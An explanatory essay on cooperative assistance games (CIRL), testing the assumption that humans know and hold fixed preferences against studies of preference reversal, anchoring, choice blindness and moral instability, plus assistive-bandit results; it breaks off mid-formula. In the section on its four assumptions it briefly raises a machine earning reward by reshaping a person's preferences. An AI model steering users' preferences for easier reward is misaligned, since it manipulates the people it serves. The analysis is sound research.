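# Do assistance games still work when people do not know, or change, what they want?

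## What is an assistance game, and what must the human know?

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that helps a person. The two act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on, and the machine has to infer it from what the person does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the model under that name, usually shortened to CIRL. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the paper, has since made the model the formal core of his programme for building AI systems that are provably beneficial to people.

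The human in this model knows what she wants. Real people are often unsure of their preferences, misjudge them, form them on the spot when asked, and revise them, sometimes under the influence of the machine that is trying to learn them. The definition shows fairly exactly where the mathematics relies on the human knowing her preferences, and that determines how much of the model still applies to real people.

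### From fixed objectives to inferred ones

Most work in AI follows what Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls the standard model, in which people write down an objective and the machine optimizes it. A route planner minimizes a quantity such as travel time, and a reinforcement learner (a program that learns by trial and error) maximizes a stream of numerical rewards. Problems arise when the written objective leaves something out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues borrow an example from Russell's textbook with Peter Norvig, in which a designer rewards a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. A more capable machine makes the problem worse because it exploits the omission more thoroughly.

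Russell's alternative consists of three principles, which he proposed in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) and restates in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The machine's only goal is to satisfy human preferences as fully as it can. It starts out unsure what those preferences are. Everything it learns about them ultimately comes from human behaviour. Russell uses "preferences" to mean a ranking of lotteries over complete futures, and he counts commands, requests and even inaction as behaviour.

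Uncertainty about the objective would change very little by itself. Russell points out that if the machine could get no further evidence, it could average over the candidate objectives and pursue the average like any other fixed goal. Uncertainty matters because the machine keeps getting evidence while it works. Under the third principle, that evidence comes from human behavior, so the scheme can work only as well as people's behavior reflects what they want.

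Assistance games build on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a formal account of the connection between preferences and behaviour. Whereas planning produces behaviour from a given reward function, IRL recovers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem for optimal behaviour. People do not behave optimally, and a machine that assumes they do will draw absurd conclusions. Russell gives the example of a chess player who blunders into a forced loss. An observer who assumed perfect rationality might conclude that the player preferred to lose.

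The usual repair is to assume that people are noisily rational, choosing better actions more often than worse ones. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the standard version as

P(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a; θ)),

where θ is the parameter that fixes the reward function, Q is the total future reward the human can expect after taking action a in state s, and β sets how rational she is. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she settles on the best action. A formula of this kind is a human model, the machine's assumption about how a person with a given θ behaves. It makes room for slips. It makes no room for a person who is wrong about θ, because Q is computed from the true θ and the errors scatter around the right answer.

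According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, IRL has two other defects as a method for assistance. First, a robot that learns a person's reward function by watching her get coffee every morning, and then adopts that function as its own, will try to get coffee for itself. Second, IRL assumes that the human acts as though nobody were watching her. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee would do better to slow down, explain, and show it where the spare beans are than to make the coffee efficiently. A model that allows for such teaching has to treat the human as a player too.

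### The definition

A CIRL game is a two-player game with identical payoffs, which a tuple ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴹ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩ describes. With H for the human and M for the machine, the components are:

- S, the set of world states, which both players observe.
- Aᴴ and Aᴹ, the actions open to the human and to the machine.
- T, the transition distribution, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and both players' actions.
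- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters. One member, θ, is the true one. It is static, and only the human observes it.
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴹ; θ), the reward function, whose value both players receive at every step.
- P₀, the prior, a probability distribution over the starting state and θ that both players know.
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The game begins with a draw of the starting state and θ from P₀. Only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the state, choose actions, see each other's choice and receive the same reward. Both policies may depend on everything that has happened so far, but only the human's may also depend on θ. An optimal solution is the pair of policies with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. R does not directly reward the human for teaching or the machine for asking questions. Good solutions include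 both because they raise the shared reward. The same reasoning underlies the off-switch game, in which an uncertain machine gains by letting the human turn it off.

The definition has hardly changed in ten years. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses it to train a building assistant in Minecraft, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) still describes the objective as "known to the human".

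### Why the game reduces to a one-player problem

Cooperative games in which each player has private information are very hard to solve in general. Each player must reason about what the other has seen, and about what the other thinks she has seen. The general problem, called a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (decentralized POMDP), is NEXP-complete, so only tiny instances can be solved in practice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that CIRL games are easier, because every CIRL game reduces to an ordinary POMDP, in which a single decision-maker cannot see part of the state and tracks that part with probabilities.

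The proof uses an imaginary coordinator that sees whatever both players see and gives each of them an instruction before each step. The machine has no private information, so its instruction is simply an action. The human privately knows only θ, so her instruction is a lookup table that assigns an action to every possible θ. In an example from Malik and colleagues, the human wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, and one possible table tells her to prepare bread if she wants the sandwich and tomatoes if she wants the soup. The coordinator does not know which meal she wants, but because it wrote the table, it can use what she picks up to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

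The remaining problem has one player and a hidden state (s, θ), so it has |S| times |Θ| states. The machine therefore needs to remember only its current belief about θ, because there is an optimal pair of policies in which behaviour depends on the history only through that belief and the current state of the world.

The human can use the lookup table only if she knows θ. She can't obey "tomatoes if you want soup", for example, unless she knows whether she wants soup. If she has only some private evidence about θ, such as memories of meals she has liked, the table must assign an action to every possible body of evidence, and the hidden state must include her history of observations as well as θ. The general decentralized problem also requires tracking such histories, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute the exponential saving in CIRL to θ being the only private information.

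Later refinements also assume that the human knows θ. The coordinator must consider |Aᴴ|^|Θ| tables, which comes to 59,049 with three human actions and ten values of θ. Malik and colleagues remove this factor. In their method, a planner that knows the machine's intended responses works out what a fully informed human would do for each θ, so it need not search over tables. The method also allows for a noisily rational human, but she still knows θ exactly. Laidlaw and colleagues instead hold the human's policy fixed, which makes her part of the machine's environment, but that policy also takes θ as an input.

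### Paperclips and staples

The 2016 paper gives a small example in which a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The machine's prior on θ is uniform. The human moves first and makes two items, choosing [2,0], [1,1] or [0,2], where the first number counts paperclips and the second counts staples. The machine then makes [90,0], [50,50] or [0,90], and the game ends.

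Since the machine moves last and will learn nothing more, only the mean of its belief matters. Ninety staples are worth more than fifty of each when 90(1 − mean) exceeds 50, or when the mean is below 4/9. Ninety paperclips are worth more than either alternative when the mean is above 5/9.

A human with θ = 0.49 very slightly prefers staples to paperclips. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, one of each 1.00, and two paperclips 0.98. If she acts as though the machine were not there, she makes two staples. A machine that expects this behaviour infers that θ is below 0.5, estimates it at 0.25 and makes ninety staples, bringing the total value to 46.92. If she instead gives up 0.02 by making one of each, the machine makes fifty of each and the total is 51.00. Russell uses these two totals in *Provably Beneficial AI*, a set of lecture slides, to show why the human has reason to teach the machine.

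She should make one of each when θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554. One of each followed by fifty of each is worth 51 whatever θ is, because θ and 1 − θ sum to one. Two staples followed by ninety more are worth 92(1 − θ), which is greater than 51 when θ is below 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, two paperclips followed by ninety more are worth more than 51 when θ is above 51/92, or about 0.554. A machine that expects her to follow this rule will estimate θ at about 0.22 if she makes two staples, 0.50 if she makes one of each and 0.78 if she makes two paperclips. Its replies stay the same, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report the same interval.

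Averaged over the prior, the pair earns 69.27 when the machine learns from the human's one choice about two pieces of stationery. The pair would earn 51.5 if the machine ignored the human and 69.28 if the machine could see θ directly, so that one choice provides nearly all the benefit of full information. These averages are not in the paper but follow from its payoffs.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. Demonstrators who picked instructive routes gave the learner a better estimate of the reward than those who went straight to the best spot. The instructive demonstrators did best when the learner assumed a moderate amount of noise in their behaviour. If it assumed random behaviour, it could learn nothing from the route, and if it assumed perfect behaviour, many reward functions predicted the same route.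 But every simulated demonstrator was given the exact θ, so the experiment measures how well demonstrators can convey a known goal and does not test what happens when they are mistaken about it.

Neither the paper nor the slides cover a human who is wrong about θ, so the arithmetic below is original, though it uses their payoffs. Suppose she believes θ is 0.49 when it is really 0.9, perhaps because she has never had to hold a thick stack of paper together.

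| Human makes | Machine replies | Total reward | If θ = 0.49 | If θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [2,0] | [90,0] | 92θ | 45.08 | 82.80 |
| [1,1] | [50,50] | 51 | 51.00 | 51.00 |
| [0,2] | [0,90] | 92(1 − θ) | 46.92 | 9.20 |

She makes one of each, the machine makes fifty of each, and the total value is 51, whereas a correct signal would have led to 82.8. Both have followed their optimal policies, and the machine has correctly inferred her belief but treated it as the truth. Here her error only wastes the chance to guide the machine, since a machine with no signal would also have made fifty of each. A bigger error does harm, because the machine then makes the wrong goods. If she believes that θ is 0.1, she makes two staples, the machine makes ninety more, and the total value is 9.2, whereas a machine that ignored her actions would have produced goods worth 50.

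Under the equilibrium rule, the machine cannot recover by watching for longer, because after [1,1] it assigns probability zero to every θ outside the interval from 0.446 to 0.554. Assuming noisy rationality reduces this problem but does not remove it. Suppose that she faces the same choice repeatedly and that the machine uses the formula above with β = 1, counting only the immediate reward. A human whose θ was 0.49 would make one of each with probability 0.333, and a human whose θ was 0.9 would do so with probability 0.272. Each repetition therefore multiplies the odds in favour of 0.49 over 0.9 by about 1.22, and ten repetitions multiply them by 7.6. Random slips cancel out over time, but a false belief produces the same wrong choice every time, so more data makes the machine more confident in the wrong answer.

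### Four assumptions

The model makes four separate assumptions about what the human wants, and it is easy to run them together.

Existence is the assumption that some θ in Θ correctly describes what the human wants, so the machine has a fact to discover. Knowledge is the assumption that she observes this θ, which is why her policy can take it as an input. Noisy rationality covers the case where she knows θ but acts clumsily. In the stationery example, however, the human acts flawlessly on a false belief.

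Fixity is the assumption that θ stays the same throughout the game. Malik and colleagues build it into the transition probabilities with a factor that equals one if the next θ is the same as the present one and zero otherwise. Independence is the assumption that nothing the machine does can alter θ. The same factor enforces this, because it does not depend on the machine's action. The two assumptions still need separate treatment. If a person's tastes merely drift with age, the modeller can replace the factor with the probability of the new θ given the old one. If the machine can influence those tastes, that probability must also depend on the machine's action, and the machine may then be able to earn reward by changing the person instead of serving her. Russell himself worries that a machine might gradually mold people's preferences in ways that make them easier to satisfy.

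The questions that follow relax these assumptions one at a time, beginning with the assumption that the human knows her own values. The model's inventors never took that one literally. Russell's earlier slides, also titled *Provably Beneficial AI*, put "knows" in quotation marks when describing the human's relation to her value function. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell was asked whether it is realistic that the human observes θ at the start. He answered that the model is "wrong but perhaps useful", depending on what θ stands for. If θ stands for something like a person's welfare in the moral philosopher's sense, it could plausibly be static, but it is no longer reasonable to claim that she observes it. If it stands for how she feels from day to day, the usual assumptions about her behaviour are more plausible, but the claim that θ is static is "just wrong".

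## How well do people know their own preferences, and how stable are they?

Someone who has never tasted durian does not know whether she likes it. She may still have a settled disposition to love or hate it, in which case θ exists but she has not observed it. Not yet knowing θ violates the knowledge assumption, but she can fix this by tasting the fruit.

Misjudging one's own preferences breaks the same assumption, but the person doesn't know they are wrong. A shopper who fills his trolley when he is hungry, and later throws half the food away, was wrong about what he would want. He gives the machine a confident but false signal, as the human in the stationery example did when she believed θ was 0.49.

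Another person is choosing paint for a hallway. He has never thought about shades of grey, picks one of two because the shop is about to close, and tells his friends he always wanted it. If he had no preference before he had to choose, he constructed one, and the existence assumption fails because there was no θ to discover. What θ could refer to in such a case is a separate philosophical problem.

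Tastes also change over time. A woman who loved loud concerts at twenty may prefer quiet dinners at forty. She can know exactly what she wants at both ages, so only fixity fails. If a music service plays her one genre until she comes to prefer it, the assistant itself has changed θ, so both independence and fixity fail. The five conditions can overlap. For example, having a first child may reveal a preference and change it at the same time.

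Most of the evidence on people comes from experiments in which researchers ask about the same preference twice, changing only details that should not matter. If the two answers disagree, the person may have a stable preference but have made a mistake in expressing it, have a stable preference she does not clearly know, or have had no preference until someone asked. Mistakes in expression harm an assistance game least because they average out.

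### Prices and choices that disagree

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave pairs of bets to 261 male undergraduates across three experiments. One bet in each pair offered a high chance of a modest prize, and the other a lower chance of a larger one. The students chose the bet they would rather play and later put a price on each bet separately. Someone with a single stable ranking should put the higher price on the bet he chose, but students who had chosen the safer bet often put the higher price on the riskier one.

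In an interview that Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, one student consistently chose one bet but bid more for the other. Bet A gave him an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600 points and a 25/36 chance of losing 150. Bet B gave him a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points and a 1/36 chance of losing 100. The two are worth almost the same on average, 384.7 points for A and 386.1 for B. He chose B all three times, but bid 500, 650 and 550 for A and 400 each time for B.

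Random error is a poor explanation for the student's reversals. Suppose he had one ranking and every comparison, whether by choice or by price, independently favoured A with the same probability p. The chance that three choices all favour B while three pairs of bids all favour A is p³(1 − p)³, which is never more than 1 in 64. His case doesn't show how common the pattern is, since a student who reversed is an obvious person to interview. But the group results also lean in one direction. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people who price a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards for the bet's other features. Choosing has no such starting point, so the size of the prize dominates bids but not choices. They add that this need not be called irrational, although it counts against expected utility theory as a description of what people do. Their follow-up, *Response-Induced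 Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas, for losing bets as well as winning ones, so inexperience with gambling is not the cause.

Reversals are therefore evidence against simple noise. The student may have a true ranking that one of the two methods distorts, or may have no underlying ranking, so that each method produces its own answer.

*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) suggests that people can know which of two products they prefer without knowing what either is worth to them in dollars. In the study, 55 business students saw six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. For each product, they first said whether they would buy it for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. Their answers could lead to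 a real purchase. Students in the top fifth of social security numbers offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Each fifth contained only about eleven people, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its exact size, but the effect was significant for all six products. Yet more than 95 percent of the students valued the keyboard above a cheaper trackball.

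Ignorance of the product could explain some of this. Ariely and colleagues removed that explanation in their second experiment by asking people to price an unpleasant noise they had just heard. After a 30-second sample, some of the 132 participants considered whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. They then stated the smallest payment they would accept for 10, 30 or 60 seconds of the same noise. Those who had considered 50 cents demanded an average of 59.6 cents, against 39.8 for those who had considered 10. Everyone demanded more for longer noises. The gap between the groups persisted over nine trials, even though people heard the noise again whenever the computer drew a price above their own. It also persisted in an auction, where bids within each group of six to eight people converged towards a level that depended on the group's arbitrary starting figure.

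Another experiment bears on whether people were learning about a value they already had. Forty-four students met three similarly unpleasant noises, paired with the figures 10, 50 and 90 cents in either rising or falling order. For the last noise, students who had started at 10 cents demanded 45.3 cents and those who had started at 90 demanded 63.1, so the first figure had more influence than the latest one. If students had treated the figures as evidence about a fixed value, the order should not have mattered once they had seen all three, because Bayes' rule gives the same result in any order. Ariely and colleagues infer that people begin with a range of acceptable prices, settle on a point in it for arbitrary reasons, and then keep their later answers consistent with the first.

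This is good evidence that the students had no fixed price in mind, but much weaker evidence that they had no preferences. When an earlier group ranked the noise against ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, the arbitrary figure had no detectable effect on the ranking. The students seem to have lacked a way to convert annoyance into money. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, a later paper by the same researchers, goes further and questions whether people reliably know if a familiar activity is pleasant or unpleasant.

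A stable ranking is not enough for an assistance game. The machine in the stationery example had to compare ninety staples with fifty of each item, and that comparison depended on how much more one item was worth than the other. A machine that watched the students would also have had little evidence that the θ it inferred came from a social security number. Each student's later choices were sensible given his or her first answer, so they would all have confirmed that θ.

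### Explaining choices that one did not make

If behaviour is ambiguous, a machine could ask people for their reasons. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, tested how much those reasons depend on the choice people actually made. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of female faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face, then asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at once in 46 of 354 such trials (13 percent), and in at most 26 percent when later reports are included. Independent raters found the explanations for swapped faces just as detailed, emotional and confident as those for real choices. Some participants praised a feature that only the swapped-in face had. Others mentioned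 a feature of the face they had originally chosen, such as a smile, when the woman in the picture they now held was not smiling.

Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed and kept quiet. Detection rates vary a good deal between studies. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) swapped jams and teas, and participants caught no more than a third of the swaps overall and no more than half even when cinnamon-apple jam was swapped for bitter grapefruit. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, in which 88 people had their ratings altered, the detection rate was 40.5 percent, and forgetting alone could not account for the effect.

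The most recent test used the kind of judgment that developers collect to train language models. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose the better of two AI-written answers, twenty times each. Four of those times, the next page showed participants the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and asked them to justify the choice. Participants reported 9 percent of the 200 swaps. However, some of the justifications matched the answer the person had actually chosen. Wu also cites pupil measurements from a 2025 experiment as a sign that people may register a swap without reporting it.

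Choice blindness is weaker evidence against stable preferences than it first appears. Experimenters swap the options after the participant chooses, so a failure to notice does not show that the choice was wrong. Two faces can look quite different and be about equally attractive, so a participant may have little reason to object. The traces of the original choice also suggest that some of the original preference survived the swap. The experiments do undermine people's explanations of their choices, because people can justify an option they rejected as fluently as one they chose. A machine that asks for reasons may therefore collect evidence about the option shown rather than about what the person prefers.

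The swaps can also change what people later prefer. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note earlier findings that people come to like the swapped-in option more. Wu cites similar results for faces in later rounds of choosing, and for voting intentions after experimenters had reversed people's political answers. In those cases, a false report of what people wanted helped shift their preferences to match it. An assistant that misstates a user's preferences when summarizing them back to her could accidentally have the same effect.

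### Planning for a different appetite

Many requests to an assistant concern the future, so a person has to predict what she will want then. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered 200 employees in Amsterdam free snacks, which were either fruit or unhealthy items such as chocolate bars and crisps. Each employee chose a snack a week ahead, either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, when most people are hungry. The snack was delivered at one of the same two times of day. When the experimenters returned, they pretended to have no record of the first choice and let everyone choose again.

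| When planning | When eating | Planned an unhealthy snack | Switched from healthy to unhealthy | Switched from unhealthy to healthy | Took an unhealthy snack (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 82% | 5% | 92% |
| Satisfied | Hungry | 56% | 82% | 7% | 88% |
| Hungry | Satisfied | 44% | 69% | 0% | 83% |
| Satisfied | Satisfied | 26% | 62% | 8% | 70% |

About 70 of the roughly 100 people who had planned on fruit switched to something unhealthy, while about 5 of the roughly 100 who had planned on something unhealthy switched to fruit. This imbalance suggests that the switches were not just random slips.

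Misjudgment explains part of the pattern. Among people who would be hungry at delivery, those who chose while hungry picked an unhealthy snack 78 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for those who chose after lunch. Both groups were choosing for the same time of day, so the difference came from how hungry they were when they chose. They took the future into account, but their predictions leaned towards their current appetite.

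Misjudgment cannot easily explain why so many people switched when their hunger was the same on both occasions. Read and van Leeuwen argue that these people could consult their present appetite and knew well enough what they would be tempted by. They wanted their future selves to eat fruit and were less willing to do so themselves. A standard model of this conflict counts immediate pleasure in full and marks down everything later by an extra factor b:

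U = u₀ + b(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …),

where u₀ is the pleasure felt now, u₁ the pleasure one period later, and δ an ordinary discount factor. In Read and van Leeuwen's example, b is 0.5 and δ is 1. A healthy option yields 25 at first and 200 later, while an unhealthy one yields 100 in both periods. Chosen on the spot, the healthy option is worth 125 and the unhealthy one 150. Chosen one period ahead, they are worth 112.5 and 100, so the ranking flips. The discount factor γ in an assistance game cannot produce this flip, because delaying both options by one step multiplies both values by the same amount.

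A person in this position may know everything about her desires and still give the machine two conflicting instructions. Appetite also affects decisions that have nothing to do with food. In *Hunger increases delay discounting of food and non food rewards* (2019), people who had fasted for ten hours put less weight on later rewards, both food and non-food, than people who had recently eaten. This supports the claim that preferences fluctuate with hunger, but not the claim about misprediction, because the experiment did not test whether people could predict their later appetite.

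### The same moral question, days apart

People might hold steadier views on questions of life and death than on snacks and keyboards. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including dependent children, years of life to be gained, past violent crimes and time on the waiting list. Participants could take part in up to five sessions of 60 comparisons, about two days apart on average. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the positions of the features and patients shuffled so that people would not recognize them. In one of the six, the first patient was obese, had no children, had committed no violent crimes and had not been drinking daily. The second was of normal weight and had three children, but had committed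 two violent crimes and had been drinking daily.

Of 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed the attention checks, and the results come from the 404 of those who completed at least three sessions. On average, they departed from their own usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the comparison. The usual answer is whichever one the person gave more often, so someone who tossed a coin every time would be expected to depart from it about 34 percent of the time over six presentations and 38 percent over ten, not 50 percent. A rate of 20 percent is therefore more than half the rate expected from guessing. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, had earlier found rates of 10 to 18 percent for controversial cases in much smaller samples.

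People were less consistent when the options were close by their own standards, when they weighed more features, and when they took longer to decide. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the changes are not just random noise. The link with difficulty does not establish this, because a noisily rational person with a fixed θ would also be less consistent on harder comparisons. Under noisy rationality, the chance of picking the worse of two options is 1/(1 + exp(βd)), where d is the difference in value. A slip rate of 6 percent corresponds to βd = 2.75 and a rate of 20 percent to βd = 1.39, so halving the difference in value can account for the whole range without any change in the person.

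Better evidence of change comes from how people weighed the features. Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session and measured how often two sessions' models agreed, after correcting for chance. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew. The correlation was weak (−0.12), but a constant level of noise would not produce a trend.

The researchers then split the participants at the median on both measures. Answers and models were both relatively stable for 147 people and both unstable for 153, with 49 and 55 people in the mixed groups. Those with stable answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. Those who were unstable on both measures kept using many features and reweighting them.

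This instability made people harder for AI models to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained two kinds of neural network on each person's own choices, one of which used the two-option version of the noisily rational formula. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on everyone's choices together. The error rate of the network that used the formula was 16 percentage points higher for the doubly unstable group than for the doubly stable one. For GPT-2, which did worse than the individual networks in every group, the gap was 5 points. Some of this difficulty is unavoidable, since no model can predict random choices. But when the researchers trained a network on one session and tested it on later ones, its errors for the unstable group increased with distance from the training session. The increase was significant for three of the four training sessions. This could mean that preferences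 changed, or that participants were paying less attention by the end.

Keswani and colleagues say they cannot tell whether people who came to rely on fewer features were tired or were working out what mattered to them. The early answers are the better guide to what people value if they were tired, but the machine should trust the later ones if they were still working out their preferences. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) supports the second possibility by citing psychological evidence that the first few choices in an unfamiliar setting are often unstable and may not match the preferences a person ends up with. The study also lasted only days, while larger changes may take years, and its participants were laypeople deciding about hypothetical patients.

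### Why the same answers fit several explanations

What a machine concludes about the student with the two bets depends mostly on its model of human behaviour, which it has before he makes any choices. If the machine assumes that large prizes distort people's bids, it will conclude that he prefers B. If it assumes that people choose too cautiously, it will conclude that he prefers A. If it treats all six responses as equally noisy evidence, it will conclude that he hardly cares, which neither his choices nor his bids suggest. All three accounts fit his behaviour to some degree.

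Asking the same question more times helps resolve some of the ambiguity. Suppose someone answers the same kidney question ten times and picks the first patient eight times. If she has a fixed preference and sometimes slips, the two exceptions could fall anywhere. If she was learning what she thought, they should come near the beginning, and if she changed her mind late, near the end. The exceptions make up 20 percent of her answers in every case, but their order can help distinguish these explanations. A single sequence is still weak evidence. Two random slips in ten answers will both fall in the first two places one time in 45, so among hundreds of people with fixed preferences, some will seem to have changed their minds.

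People who are discovering a preference and people who are forming one both start out erratic and end up consistent, so this pattern cannot distinguish them. Someone who is discovering a preference should reach the same one by any reasonable route, whereas someone who is forming a preference may end up with a different one depending on the first step. Ariely and colleagues tested this by taking two groups through the same three figures in opposite orders. An assistant with one user cannot run the same test, because it cannot return her to her starting state to try the other order.

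## Can a machine help someone who is still learning what they like?

Someone who has never tasted durian has a fixed preference that she can discover by trying it. *Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, an undergraduate thesis (Chan, 2017), changed the definition of an assistance game to fit such a person. The game still begins with a random draw of θ, but neither player sees the result. Both players receive the reward at each step, and only the human sees how large it is. The machine therefore has to learn what she likes from her while she is still learning it herself. The original game is a special case in which her first reward signal reveals θ in full.

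### Tea or coffee

In Chan's first example, a robot helps a person who wants one hot drink every morning. She likes either tea or coffee, with equal probability, and gets 1 point for the drink she likes and 0 for the other. She doesn't know which one she likes until she has drunk a cup. The robot can make tea, make coffee, or leave the choice to her. If it leaves the choice to her, she makes the drink herself and loses 0.1 points.

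If she knew which drink she preferred, the robot would do best to wait one morning, see what she makes, and make the same drink from then on. But she doesn't know, so her first choice is random, and a robot that keeps copying it earns her 0.5 points a day on average. Without the robot she would earn 0.9 a day from the second morning, because one cup tells her which drink she prefers. The best plan is for the robot to make either drink on the first morning, let her choose on the second, and copy that choice afterwards. She then gets a full point every day.

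Over 15 days, these payoffs add up to 13.0 points with no robot, 7.4 with the robot that copies her first choice, and 14.4 with the robot that copies her second. The two robots differ only in which morning's choice they copy.

In a variant, there is no penalty for making a drink, but the human pessimistically expects each drink to be worth −1 and always makes whichever has looked better so far. Her first cup is worth at least 0, so she never tries the other drink, and half the time she keeps making the one she dislikes. A robot can prevent this by serving each drink once before letting her choose.

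### Beliefs about beliefs

If she makes tea on the first morning, her choice is no evidence of her taste, but if she makes it on the second morning, after a cup of coffee, it means that she disliked the coffee. To interpret a choice, the machine therefore has to estimate what she believed when she made it. It cannot observe those beliefs, because only she saw the rewards that formed them. In the original game the machine needed a probability distribution over θ, and now it also needs one over her beliefs about θ.

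These nested beliefs get large quickly. Suppose a person plays four slot machines that each pay either 1 or 0, and remembers only how often each has paid. After 50 plays, split 13, 13, 12 and 12, her memory could be in any of 14 × 14 × 13 × 13 = 33,124 states, and the machine helping her needs a probability for each.

This breaks the proof that made the original game tractable, because the human's private information is now her whole experience, which grows every round. Chan restores a one-player problem by limiting her memory to a fixed set of states, Φ, which gives a POMDP with |S| · |Θ| · |Φ| hidden states. A second theorem also assumes that she learns in a fixed way that the machine knows. The machine then chooses only its own actions, without searching through tables for her, but its designer must know how she learns.

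### The assistive bandit

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, studied the idea in a setting simple enough for theorems. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines, called arms, each with its own unknown average payout. A player has to divide her pulls between trying the arms out and using the one that looks best. In the assistive version, each round has three steps:

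1. The human asks for an arm, on the basis of the pulls and payouts so far.
2. The machine pulls that arm or a different one.
3. The human sees which arm the machine pulled and what it paid. The machine never sees the payout.

Regret measures how much the pair loses by not always pulling the best arm. If μ* is the average payout of the best arm, μₖ that of arm k, and Tₖ the number of times the machine has pulled arm k in T rounds, then

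regret(T) = Σₖ (μ* − μₖ) · Tₖ.

A pair is consistent if regret(T)/T goes to zero, meaning that the share of its pulls that go to bad arms shrinks toward zero. This may still take a very long time, so a stricter standard also limits how fast regret grows. In general, regret grows at least in proportion to log T, even for a player who sees every payout.

Someone who already knows the best arm and only occasionally picks the wrong one is much easier to help. The machine can pull whichever arm she has requested most often, and its total regret stays finite however long the game lasts. If she picks at random among four arms a tenth of the time, the paper's bound is fewer than two pulls of each worse arm in total.

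The same rule can fail for a learner. The proof in the paper uses one arm whose value the human knows and one whose value she doesn't. Suppose, for illustration, that the known arm always gives a reward of 0.5, while the unknown arm gives 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0, for an average of 0.8. She always asks for the arm with the better record. She tries the unknown arm first and happens to get 0. Its record is now worse than 0.5, so she asks for the known arm, and the machine, breaking the tie in favour of her latest request, pulls it. She has learned nothing new about the unknown arm, so she keeps asking for the known one, and its lead in requests keeps growing. The machine therefore pulls the known arm in every later round, and the pair gets 0.3 less per round than the unknown arm would give on average.

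The machine did not help this learner, but it did not harm her either, because she would have got stuck on her own too. The robot that copied the first morning's drink did harm its owner, who would have found the right drink without it.

A small change to the rule fixes the problem. The machine still pulls the arm she has requested most often, but it also sets aside some rounds, less and less often, to try every arm in turn, whatever she asks for. If these trials fell on rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, they would take up only 1,000 of the first million rounds, yet the number of trials of each arm would grow without limit. Her records converge to the true averages, her requests settle on the best arm, and the average reward lost per round shrinks to zero. Chan and colleagues prove that this makes the pair consistent whenever the human is noisily greedy, meaning that she requests the arm with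 the best record more often than any other.

### Why a worse player can make a better partner

Win-stay-lose-shift is a crude way to play a bandit. The player repeats an arm that has just paid and switches to another at random when it hasn't. If one arm pays 80 percent of the time and the other 50 percent, she stays on the better arm for five pulls on average and on the worse one for two. She therefore spends two sevenths of her pulls on the worse arm, and her play doesn't improve with experience.

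She asks for the arm that the machine just pulled again if it paid 1, and for a different arm if it paid 0. Her next request therefore reveals every payout, so the machine can run the best known bandit algorithm as though it had seen the rewards itself. Together they reach the optimal regret for a single player with full information, although the human alone is not even consistent.

The result depends on payouts having only two values and on the machine being free to ignore her requests, which lets her use them as signals without suffering the consequences. When every request takes effect, she loses some of the payout by switching after each bad result.

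A further theorem puts a floor under how much she must communicate. If the machine picks the wrong one of N arms with probability at most f, her requests so far must carry at least

(1 − f) · log₂ N − 1

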